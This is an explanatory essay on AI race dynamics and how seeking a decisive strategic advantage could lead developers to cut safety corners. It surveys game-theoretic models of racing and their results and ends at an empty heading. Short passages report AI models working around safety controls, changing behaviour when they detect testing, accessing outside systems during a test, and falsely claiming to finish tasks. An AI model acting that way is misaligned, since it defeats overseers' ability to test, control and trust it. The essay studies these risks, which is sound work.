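# Racing for Decisive Strategic Advantage and Cutting Corners on AI Safety

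## What a decisive strategic advantage is and how seeking one could weaken safety

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or power large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. Some people in AI companies and governments believe that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI could gain one. That belief may itself be dangerous, because a developer who expects the winner to take everything has a strong reason to hurry, and making an AI system safe takes time.

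The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than any human. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, quotes his definition as an advantage sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to hold that position indefinitely. A company whose model leads the market for two years would fall far short of either definition.

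Even with hindsight, it can be hard to tell whether a lead was decisive. Commenters on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading group on Bostrom's book, disagreed about the United States' first few atomic bombs. One argued that the country could have used them to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived losing some cities.

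### Why AI might confer such an advantage

Technological leads usually erode as others copy the leader. The argument that AI is an exception starts with its ability to help with AI research, which might let a leader get further ahead. Bostrom expressed this as an equation in which the rate at which a system's intelligence *I* grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it.

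If people supply a constant effort *c*, and the difficulty of improving the system falls in inverse proportion to its intelligence *I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. This is steady exponential growth, and Bostrom sets the doubling time at 18 months. If the system also works on itself, the effort becomes *c* + *I*, so d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. Bostrom calls the point where the system contributes as much as the people do the crossover. From there, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold gain takes just under 18 months. The result depends heavily on the assumption about difficulty. If difficulty stays constant, the same feedback gives only exponential growth, and a rival six months behind stays a fixed multiple behind. Bostrom offered the numbers as an illustration, since nobody knows how the difficulty will change.

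A modest head start could matter a great deal if growth speeds up in this way. In another of Bostrom's examples, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see the early stages of this process in the part that AI coding agents now play in building AI. Anthropic reports its own measurement in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. In September 2026 the company judged the model still well below its own researchers and engineers. It also found that the model was speeding up the company's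 research in line with earlier trends, with no sign of a sudden break from them.

A state leading in AI would still have to turn that lead into power over other states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a national project would automate AI development first and then the development of other technologies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists new weapons and superhuman hacking among the hoped-for results. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in his essay *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage". Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the leader would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. It might do so by finding that power's submarines and mobile launchers, or by building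 an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that AI systems able to replace human workers could also give their developer an economic lead large enough to turn into stable control. But in the discussion under Grace's post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments could seize its assets. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, now have far more than a billion dollars to spend, so they would need a smaller productivity gain, but governments could still seize their assets.

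### The main doubt: rivals catch up

AI capabilities spread among competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. These advantages did not produce a durable gap in capability, partly because training methods keep getting more efficient, so a competitor that is behind can reach the same level with far fewer resources. Theft also helps competitors catch up. Bostrom's survey of six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to crewed spaceflight, put the gap between the two superpowers at one month to five years, with espionage and public information often helping the side that was behind.

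A short lead over rivals may be useless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against Racing to AGI* that very advanced AI might well let its owner dominate rivals who have only today's systems, but give no decisive advantage over rivals who are slightly behind. The leader would face the rivals that exist when the advanced system arrives, and those rivals might also resort to sabotage or even a military strike before the leader could use its lead.

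Bostrom answered that catching up can get harder as the gap widens. A racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front, and similarly a project that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's methods well enough to copy them. The leader may also learn to stop leaks. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast AI will progress. Christiano, too, accepted that very fast and surprising progress could give a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional. The record of US and Chinese models up to 2025 supports the doubters, but people still did most of the research then, so it is weaker evidence about a period when AI does most of it.

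### What safety testing and alignment work consist of

Safety testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before its developer releases it or uses it internally. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

Anthropic's system card, which runs to more than 200 pages, shows what this involved in 2026. Testers used manual and automated tests to check whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer systems or run an influence campaign. Anthropic tested several snapshots from training, including a version without safeguards, and brought in outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR. It also monitored the model's use inside the company and found it working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. A test with a few hundred responses would usually miss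 a behaviour that rare, which is one reason thorough testing takes so much computing power.

Alignment is harder, because developers can't tell from a model's good behaviour why it behaves well. Training rewards a model for doing what the trainer wants, and as Rendall and colleagues explain, many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Capable models can also often tell when they are being tested, and some change their behaviour in response. Developers therefore study the model's internals and search its training data for tasks that reward cheating. If they find a fault, they may have to change the training and test the model again.

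Safety work competes with capability work for the same researchers and chips. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, in August 2026 while it strengthened safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test. Safety measures can also make the product worse. To keep a margin against misuse, Anthropic accepted that the filters on Fable 5.1 would block some harmless requests.

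Still, competition may not reduce all of this work equally. Anthropic also tests for false claims to have finished a task, which customers dislike as much as safety researchers do. Work is most at risk if customers wouldn't notice its absence.

### From the prize to the shortcut

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes two teams that both understand how difficult alignment is but are still tempted to move resources away from safety to win. The argument can be broken into five steps, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

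1. **A developer believes in the prize.** Public statements are weak evidence, since talk of a race can also attract investors or win over a government. Private letters and costly decisions are better.
2. **It believes a rival is close.** What counts is what its leaders thought at the time, whatever the rival was really doing.
3. **It accepts more risk for the sake of winning.** The evidence should show that leaders knew of a danger and went ahead because of the rival.
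4. **It does less safety work.** This calls for a comparison with what the same developer would have done with no rival close by.
5. **Disaster becomes likelier.** Someone has to show that the missing work would have found or prevented something serious, and that the developer would have acted on it.

It is much easier to document that a developer rushed than to document what the rushing caused. For example, a developer may skip a test that would have found no problems, in which case skipping it does no harm.

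Developers who believe a decisive strategic advantage is possible may not accept more risk to get it, either. A developer who thinks superintelligence could conquer the world should also see that an uncontrolled one could destroy its maker, which is a reason for care. Much then depends on how close the rival is. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), imagines a safety mechanism that takes six more months to design, build and test once the rest of the system works. A developer with a long lead can take the six months, but in a tight race, waiting may hand the lead to someone less careful. The same holds if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to race, agrees that a tight race is the most dangerous kind and concludes that the country should get further ahead.

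If the sceptics are right that no one can gain a decisive strategic advantage, developers could still cut corners on safety and get no such advantage in return. Rendall and colleagues write that otherwise responsible actors might cut corners because they worry that a rival could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. They might do so even if no rival is close. Bostrom observed that the Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they wrongly thought Germany was close to having one. People may be making a similar mistake about China today. Rendall and colleagues find that China, at least in public, neither talks nor behaves as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they add that it may start to if the belief that there is a race spreads.

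### Three prizes that produce the same haste

A hurried developer may want dominance over all rivals, including states, or it may want revenue and market share. Bostrom notes that copying an idea takes time, so whoever has it first briefly enjoys an effective monopoly even if the idea is public. A goal between these two is a lasting lead over the industry, where a company stays ahead for many years because it keeps its customers and talent, but still answers to governments and courts. Critch and Krueger write simply of teams that hope for "wealth or power", and the motives look alike from outside because any of them could lead a developer to shorten a test.

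Seeking revenue and seeking dominance may differ in how much danger a developer will tolerate. A company that wants revenue would lose it in a disaster, but someone who finds a rival's victory unbearable may accept much more risk. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials in that position would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Formal models define the link between the prize and the accepted risk exactly. Developers might also cut corners in different places. Revenue depends mainly on releasing a product, so commercial pressure should most affect the tests before release. Dominance could come from a model that is only used internally, so seeking it would also put pressure on the checks before internal use. This distinction is rough at best, because revenue from today's model pays for training the next.

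### Faster testing that cuts no corners

Corner-cutting here means doing less safety work than the developer would have done had no rival been close. A short testing period does not prove that a developer cut corners. AINews reports that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on which safeguards a model needs at each level of danger, provides for more automated tests because model updates now come more often, while experts still carry out deeper investigations. A small update to a well-studied model may also need less new work than a model trained from scratch. The safeguards must still meet the same standard. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

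Automation can hide a loss of quality in testing, though. Anthropic ran an automated test of whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could conduct influence campaigns, and called the result inconclusive. The model had apparently reached the top of the test's scale, and the people it was trying to influence were simulated. A developer could run such a test in an afternoon and learn little from it. Better signs that a developer has cut corners are that it dropped a planned test, launched before the results were in, or relaxed a requirement after a rival's release. A long schedule can also hide cut corners if the new model is so much more capable that it needed even more time.

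## How the size of the prize sets the accepted risk

A short calculation gives the most danger that a self-interested developer would accept for the sake of winning. Suppose that if it rushes, it is certain to win but causes a disaster with probability *p*, and that if it holds back, its rival wins safely. Let *W*, *L* and *D* be the values it places on winning, losing and disaster. Rushing is worth (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD* on average and holding back is worth *L*, so the developer gains by rushing when

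*p* < (*W* − *L*)/(*W* − *D*).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the chance of disaster at which rushing stops being worthwhile. For a developer that values winning at 100, losing at 60 and disaster at 0, this risk is 40/100, or 40%. If the value of winning doubles to 200 and nothing else changes, the break-even risk rises to 140/200, or 70%. If winning stays at 100 but disaster is worth −1,000, it falls to 40/1,100, about 3.6%.

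A decisive strategic advantage raises the break-even risk because it makes winning better and losing worse. In the case where disaster is worth −1,000, a government that expects the winner to subjugate it might value losing at −500, which would raise its break-even risk from 3.6% to about 55%. Even officials who take disaster seriously could accept the double-digit risk that Rendall and colleagues worry about, if they see the gap between winning and losing as at least a tenth as large as the gap between winning and disaster.

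The rule changes if holding back means that nobody builds the system. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), an essay against the claim that the United States and China are bound to race, sets the value of that outcome at zero. The break-even risk is then *W*/(*W* − *D*), and the value of losing no longer matters. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, each side prefers a mutual halt once the risk passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The essay responds to a post by Hunter Ash, who thought the risk would have to be "well north of 50%", which is right only for someone who thinks disaster is about as bad as winning is good. One commenter suggested that some leaders might come close to this view, since superintelligence could save them personally from ageing and death.

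### When the rival takes risks too

A developer may doubt that its rival would win safely. If the rival's victory carries a risk *q* of disaster, holding back is worth (1 − *q*)*L* + *qD*, and the break-even risk rises to

(*W* − *L*)/(*W* − *D*) + *q*(*L* − *D*)/(*W* − *D*).

Suppose a developer values winning at 100, a safe win by its rival at 60 and disaster at 0. If the rival goes from taking no risk to taking a 20% risk, the developer's break-even risk rises from 40% to 52%. If the developer values disaster at −1,000 instead, its break-even risk rises from 3.6% to about 23%. A developer that dreads disaster this much accepts little risk when its rival is careful, but it will accept slightly more risk than a rival that is not. If each side reasons this way about the other, each can justify taking slightly more risk.

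*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) examines the extreme case, in which both players face the same chance of disaster whoever deploys first. *D* then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so only the gap between winning and losing matters. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy despite a negative expected result the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse. These results assume that waiting does not make a player any safer. The size of the disaster matters again if the rival would be more careful in a calmer race, or if the player's own system would have been the more dangerous one.

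*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between pausing and racing. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the prize is winner-takes-all, and technological uncertainty is at the paper's lower setting. By the paper's formulas, a state will then pause alongside a pausing rival if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races regardless, the state will pause only if catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. Cutting the winner's advantage by 30% lowers these thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. In this example, changing what a state expects of its rival shifts the threshold far more than a 30% cut in the prize.

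### A race between several teams

We have assumed so far that rushing guarantees victory. In most races it only improves the odds, and competitors can rush too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model with both features. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016 and became the starting point for much of the later work.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

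A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, which runs from 0 (a rival's safe win is as good as one's own) to 1 (it is as bad as a disaster). Putting these values into the break-even rule gives (1 − (1 − *e*))/(1 − 0) = *e*, so enmity equals the break-even risk. The developer with values of 100, 60 and 0 has an enmity of 0.4.

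*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) explains that enmity can be high either because the players are old rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing does great harm. Even bitter rivals have little reason to skimp on safety when racing to build a next-generation fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage, however, can produce high enmity even between players who have no particular quarrel.

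The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At µ = 1 the two matter equally, so the weakest possible team with no precautions ties with the strongest possible team with full precautions. As µ approaches zero, capability hardly matters and the teams take no precautions. Raising µ always lowers the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards methods where skipping precautions brings little advantage.

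#### If nobody knows how capable anyone is

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This could describe AI developers, who know their resources better than they know how hard the problem is. All the teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

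Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning safely has probability *s*, while letting a rival win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es* and the expected gain is ε*es*/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when *es*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

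*s* = µ/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

#### If teams know their own or each other's capability

With private information, each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others'. It chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams choose more safety because they are likely to win anyway, while weaker teams take more risk for a chance of winning.

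With public information, every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader's safety level depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by going just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so overtaking is better whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*. The leader therefore keeps its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if the gap is larger than *e*. With an enmity *e* of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

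Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives these chances of disaster at µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column, though by very different amounts. At an enmity of 0.5, two uninformed teams take no risk, even though a team would accept up to a 50% risk to turn certain defeat by a safe rival into certain victory. They take none because giving up a little safety adds too little to their chance of winning.

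Information increases the risk in all four rows. Two uninformed teams with an enmity of 1 both choose a safety level of 0.5. If each team learns its own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses *x*/2, so only the strongest possible team is as careful as before. When enmity is 0.5, learning everyone's capability is less harmful than learning only one's own, because a quarter of the time the leader is more than 0.5 ahead and can be completely safe. When µ is large, learning everyone's capability is more harmful. A winner that knows only its own capability is then dangerous only if every team is weak, which is very unlikely, whereas a winner that knows everyone's is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close.

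More teams usually mean more danger. In the uninformed case, this is because a team that would have won anyway only one time in five loses less by being reckless than one that would have won half the time. The exception is when teams have private information and µ is high, because the best of many teams is then unlikely to be weak. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

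#### Sharing the prize

If enmity drives the risk, sharing the prize should reduce that risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the model, under which the winner gives part of its prize to good causes. The winner and losers both value the donations, so the gap between winning and losing shrinks. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as winning, an enmity of 1 becomes 0.5. In the table, that change lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42% for two teams with public information at µ = 1.

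The remedy also depends on the firms believing that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage almost certainly could, so the remedy is least reliable when the prize is largest.

### How much a small lead counts

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues brought luck into the contest. Two states have performance levels *k*₁ and *k*₂, each equal to capability minus safety, and the first state wins with probability

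exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

Decisiveness, *m*, sets how strongly a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 73% at *m* = 10 and more than 99% at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the contest approaches Armstrong and colleagues' version.

The effect on safety is clearest when two states are equally capable and know it. If one lowers its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. The lower safety also reduces its expected payoff by ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a safety level of *s* = 2/(*me*), capped at 1. At an enmity of 0.9, the two states choose complete safety when *m* is 2, a safety level of 0.44 when *m* is 5 and 0.22 when *m* is 10.

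This is why Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information about capabilities is safer than private information, except when the race is highly decisive. If two states learn from public information that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they learn that they are close, they cut safety sharply. In a highly decisive race, close rivals take so much risk that private information is safer. As decisiveness falls, close rivals quickly lose their reason to cut corners, as the formula shows, and the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the harm of discovering a narrow one. Safety improves more slowly under private information, because a weak state still doesn't know whether its rival is far ahead or just as weak, and keeps taking risks. In the case they plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the ranking switches at about *m* = 6. When states know nothing about capabilities,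 even their own, the race is always at least as safe as it is under private information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of private information. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. The example partly fits the model's account of a state that thinks it is behind, since Emery-Xu and colleagues show hurried building but cite no precautions that the Americans skipped.

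Nobody has a good way to measure decisiveness in a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in early research, where luck plays a large part, and high when the new technology is a modest step beyond an existing one. If that is right, a race between developers scaling up the same kind of model should be more dangerous than a search for an unknown method, even if the prize is the same.

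### A large prize and a decisive contest

People use "winner takes all" for both a large prize and a decisive contest, so the two are easy to confuse. Even when the prize is enormous, cutting corners achieves little if the race is close to a lottery. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose complete safety at any level of enmity when decisiveness (*m*) is zero. Under the formula *s* = 2/(*me*), doubling either decisiveness or enmity (*e*) halves safety (*s*).

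Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result with a simpler game. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second *B*, and if either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that develops normally against an accelerating rival comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does if

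(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left-hand side is the increase in a country's chance of winning from accelerating, multiplied by the gap between the prizes. If *A* is 100 and *B* is 60, the gap is 40. If accelerating cuts the slower country's chance from 50% to 30%, it is worthwhile as long as the shared cost is below 8. If it cuts the chance only to 45%, the limit is 2. Above the limit, it is also stable for both countries to develop normally, provided each trusts the other to do so.

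*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies competing for a commercial prize and varies only how decisive the contest is. Each company decides once what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, the companies devote 50% to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When the contest is half as decisive, they devote 8% and the chance falls to 49%. When it is twice as decisive, they devote 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance rises to 81%. Changing the prize affects this choice in the same way, because the pressure to race depends on the prize's share of what is at stake multiplied by the decisiveness of the contest.

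Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the baseline decisiveness to make the companies race at the speed he had assumed, so these percentages aren't forecasts. Comparing the three cases is more informative than looking at any one of them. Gan's companies want only commercial leadership, but a moderate prize in a decisive contest can produce as much haste as a vast prize in an uncertain one.

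### Four assumptions that do a lot of the work

The argument that a larger prize leads players to accept more risk assumes a single winner. If rivals can soon catch up, losing is less bad, enmity is lower and players accept less risk. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also raises this possibility of catching up. Abraham and colleagues note that coming second could even be better than winning, if the laggard benefits from the leader's work. In their formula, *A* − *B* would then be negative, and accelerating would never be worthwhile. But players' behaviour depends on whether they believe there will be a single winner.

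Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that safety always slows a team down, so every bit of it lowers the team's score. That doesn't hold for safety work that customers also value. Abraham and colleagues add that haste could cause small accidents, which might turn the public against AI and slow everyone down. If so, a reckless developer might not be faster.

Competition can cancel part of the benefit of safety work. Gan tried making safety research 25% more productive. If the companies had kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 75% to 63%, but they raced faster in response, and it fell only to 66%. Forcing every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% lowered the chance to about 54%, even though the companies again sped up.

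The model assumes that each player chooses once and knows the risk. Real developers revise their plans many times, and other models let players watch each other and stop. Knowing the risk may be the more generous assumption, because a real developer can only compare its break-even risk with the risk it believes it is running, which may be wrong. A developer with a break-even risk of 3.6% will rush if its engineers estimate the risk at 2%, even if the true risk is 10%, and a smaller prize might not have stopped it. Some of what looks like a willingness to gamble for a prize could therefore be overconfidence.

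This analysis assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a laggard might also test or deploy a dangerous system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety also affect the risk, both states chose less safety, because each state's precautions still set it back just as much in the race but now reduced only part of the danger. In the uninformed case with an enmity of 1, safety falls by half if winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, unless it started at its maximum. The race itself might also lead to disaster. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a prize big enough to justify racing also raises the risk of war between great powers, which the winner could not prevent by testing its system more.

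Yet the same change can favour restraint if players are able to stop altogether. In a comment, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*'s author pointed out that if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause a disaster, then at a high enough risk each side does better to pause even while the other builds. A second project would then add to the total risk, whereas when only the winner matters it just replaces one risk with another. The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model can lower or raise their safety but can't leave the race.

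## Models of races over time: when rivals keep going and when they stop

Unlike the one-shot models, several models let players delay deployment until they understand a system better, or slow down when they see a rival slowing down. In some of these models, self-interested rivals stop or slow down even though nobody forces them to.

### Deploying now or waiting to learn

In the working draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing for a decisive strategic advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. At the top level, it has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely. Below that, it can wait or deploy the most capable version it knows how to build. At the middle level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More capable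 versions are more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

Enmity, *e*, has the same meaning as in the one-shot model, and it affects whether a laggard deploys early. Suppose a laggard will certainly lose if it waits, but if it deploys now, it has a 10% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and an 80% chance of achieving nothing. Winning is better than losing by *e*, and disaster is worse than losing by 1 − *e*, so deploying now is better than waiting if enmity is above 0.5. If the chance of winning were only 2.5% and the chance of disaster were still 10%, enmity would have to be above 0.8.

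A laggard that catches up has less reason to gamble, because it might still win by waiting and can now match its old system's capability with less danger. The most worrying competitor is therefore one that hates the prospect of losing and is behind, but not hopelessly. Facing such a rival, the leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, by contrast, a wider gap never makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues get that result only when enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to have a real chance.

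Their result requires that a state can win outright with technology its rival has already surpassed. That seems plausible for a weapon that works well at an early stage, but less so if only the most advanced AI could give anyone dominance, because a state that was behind would then gain nothing by deploying early.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a way to keep the laggard out of the race. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. According to Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, the leader has a reason to offer this deal as long as the laggard is not too close behind.

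#### When safer technology leads to more danger

The option to wait also changes the effect of safety research. Stafford and colleagues give an example in which enmity is 0.3 and one state leads. If the most capable version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. If the chance is between 17% and 20%, they deploy the most capable version once they are level. Below about 17%, they deploy it immediately, whether they are ahead, behind or level.

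Research that lowered the danger of a deployment from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Once the states are already deploying the most capable version, any further safety improvement lowers the overall risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner, so safety research is more likely to help them than states that were already being careful. In Gan's model, faster racing by companies cancelled only part of the benefit of better safety research, but in this model the states' response can outweigh the benefit entirely.

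Stafford and colleagues apply this to fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries have held off fielding partly because they fear mistakes. A modest gain in reliability might persuade them to field the weapons. The draft suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large, or work on making a less powerful version safe enough to replace the dangerous one. These examples assume the states reach the safest equilibrium available to them, so rivals that coordinate badly could end up less safe.

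### How far two firms go before they stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let rivals respond to each other directly. Two firms each advance their technology at a constant speed until they decide to stop, and they cannot restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard of a disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

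Continuing raises a firm's future profits by some percentage per unit of time but also exposes those profits to the hazard. If its rival's technology does not change, the firm should continue as long as the percentage gain exceeds the hazard rate.

Under this rule, two equally advanced firms do not go past the point at which each would stop if it could count on the other to advance no further. If one firm stops there, the other sees this and has no reason to continue alone. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, the other will too.

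The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop. In the model, a rival's progress never weakens a firm's incentive to advance, and may strengthen it. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a firm whose rival has made no progress.

In one of the paper's examples, progress enlarges the market at a rate of 0.3, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit of time. If both firms always get half the market, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. By then, the chance that a disaster has occurred is about 22%. If a firm one unit ahead instead gets 73% of the market, the lower limit on the hazard at which they stop becomes 0.43 and the upper limit 0.8, which puts the chance of disaster between 44% and 78%. These firms run a very large risk even with perfect visibility, because each still gains from being slightly ahead.

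#### If news travels slowly

In practice, a firm may not learn immediately that its rival has stopped. Until it does, the rival loses ground and remains exposed to the hazard the firm is creating. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and in that equilibrium disaster is certain. There may also be equilibria in which the firms stop, but they won't necessarily reach one.

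The longest delay at which stopping first is still worthwhile depends on what the firms would lose. In another example, racing on leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, and stopping together is worth about 8.5 times as much as racing on. Stopping first is then worthwhile as long as the rival takes less than 15 units, on average, to notice. At that limit, the rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing before disaster, but a safe outcome is valuable enough to justify the attempt.

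With faster news, each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, since the second to stop gains some ground. But that advantage gets smaller as the delay gets shorter. Under fairly general conditions, the average distance that the firms travel past the upper limit also shrinks, roughly in proportion to the delay.

#### If firms distrust each other

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop. In the same example, with an average delay of two units, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, the firms may stop together or race forever. Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and racing forever becomes less likely as that chance rises. At 50%, two firms that are in fact rational race forever at most about 4% of the time.

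These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example. Firms that see less danger need more trust to avoid it. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, then under the paper's formulas, the firms would need about 38% confidence before they could avoid racing forever.

Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can also make distrustful firms less likely to stop. Suppose two firms could agree to stop at a set time, but each thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. When news takes three units of time to arrive, waiting for proof that the other has stopped is too dangerous, so the agreement can hold. When it takes one unit, each firm would rather keep racing until it has proof, so the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes the better choice only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units.

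The upper limit also assumes that stopping is permanent. If firms could restart, threats to restart might keep a race going beyond that limit, but they might also persuade both firms to stop earlier. If existing systems remained dangerous after development ended, stopping would no longer remove the hazard. A uniformly higher hazard could then make the race longer, because the firms would have less future profit to protect.

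### Keeping pace with safety research

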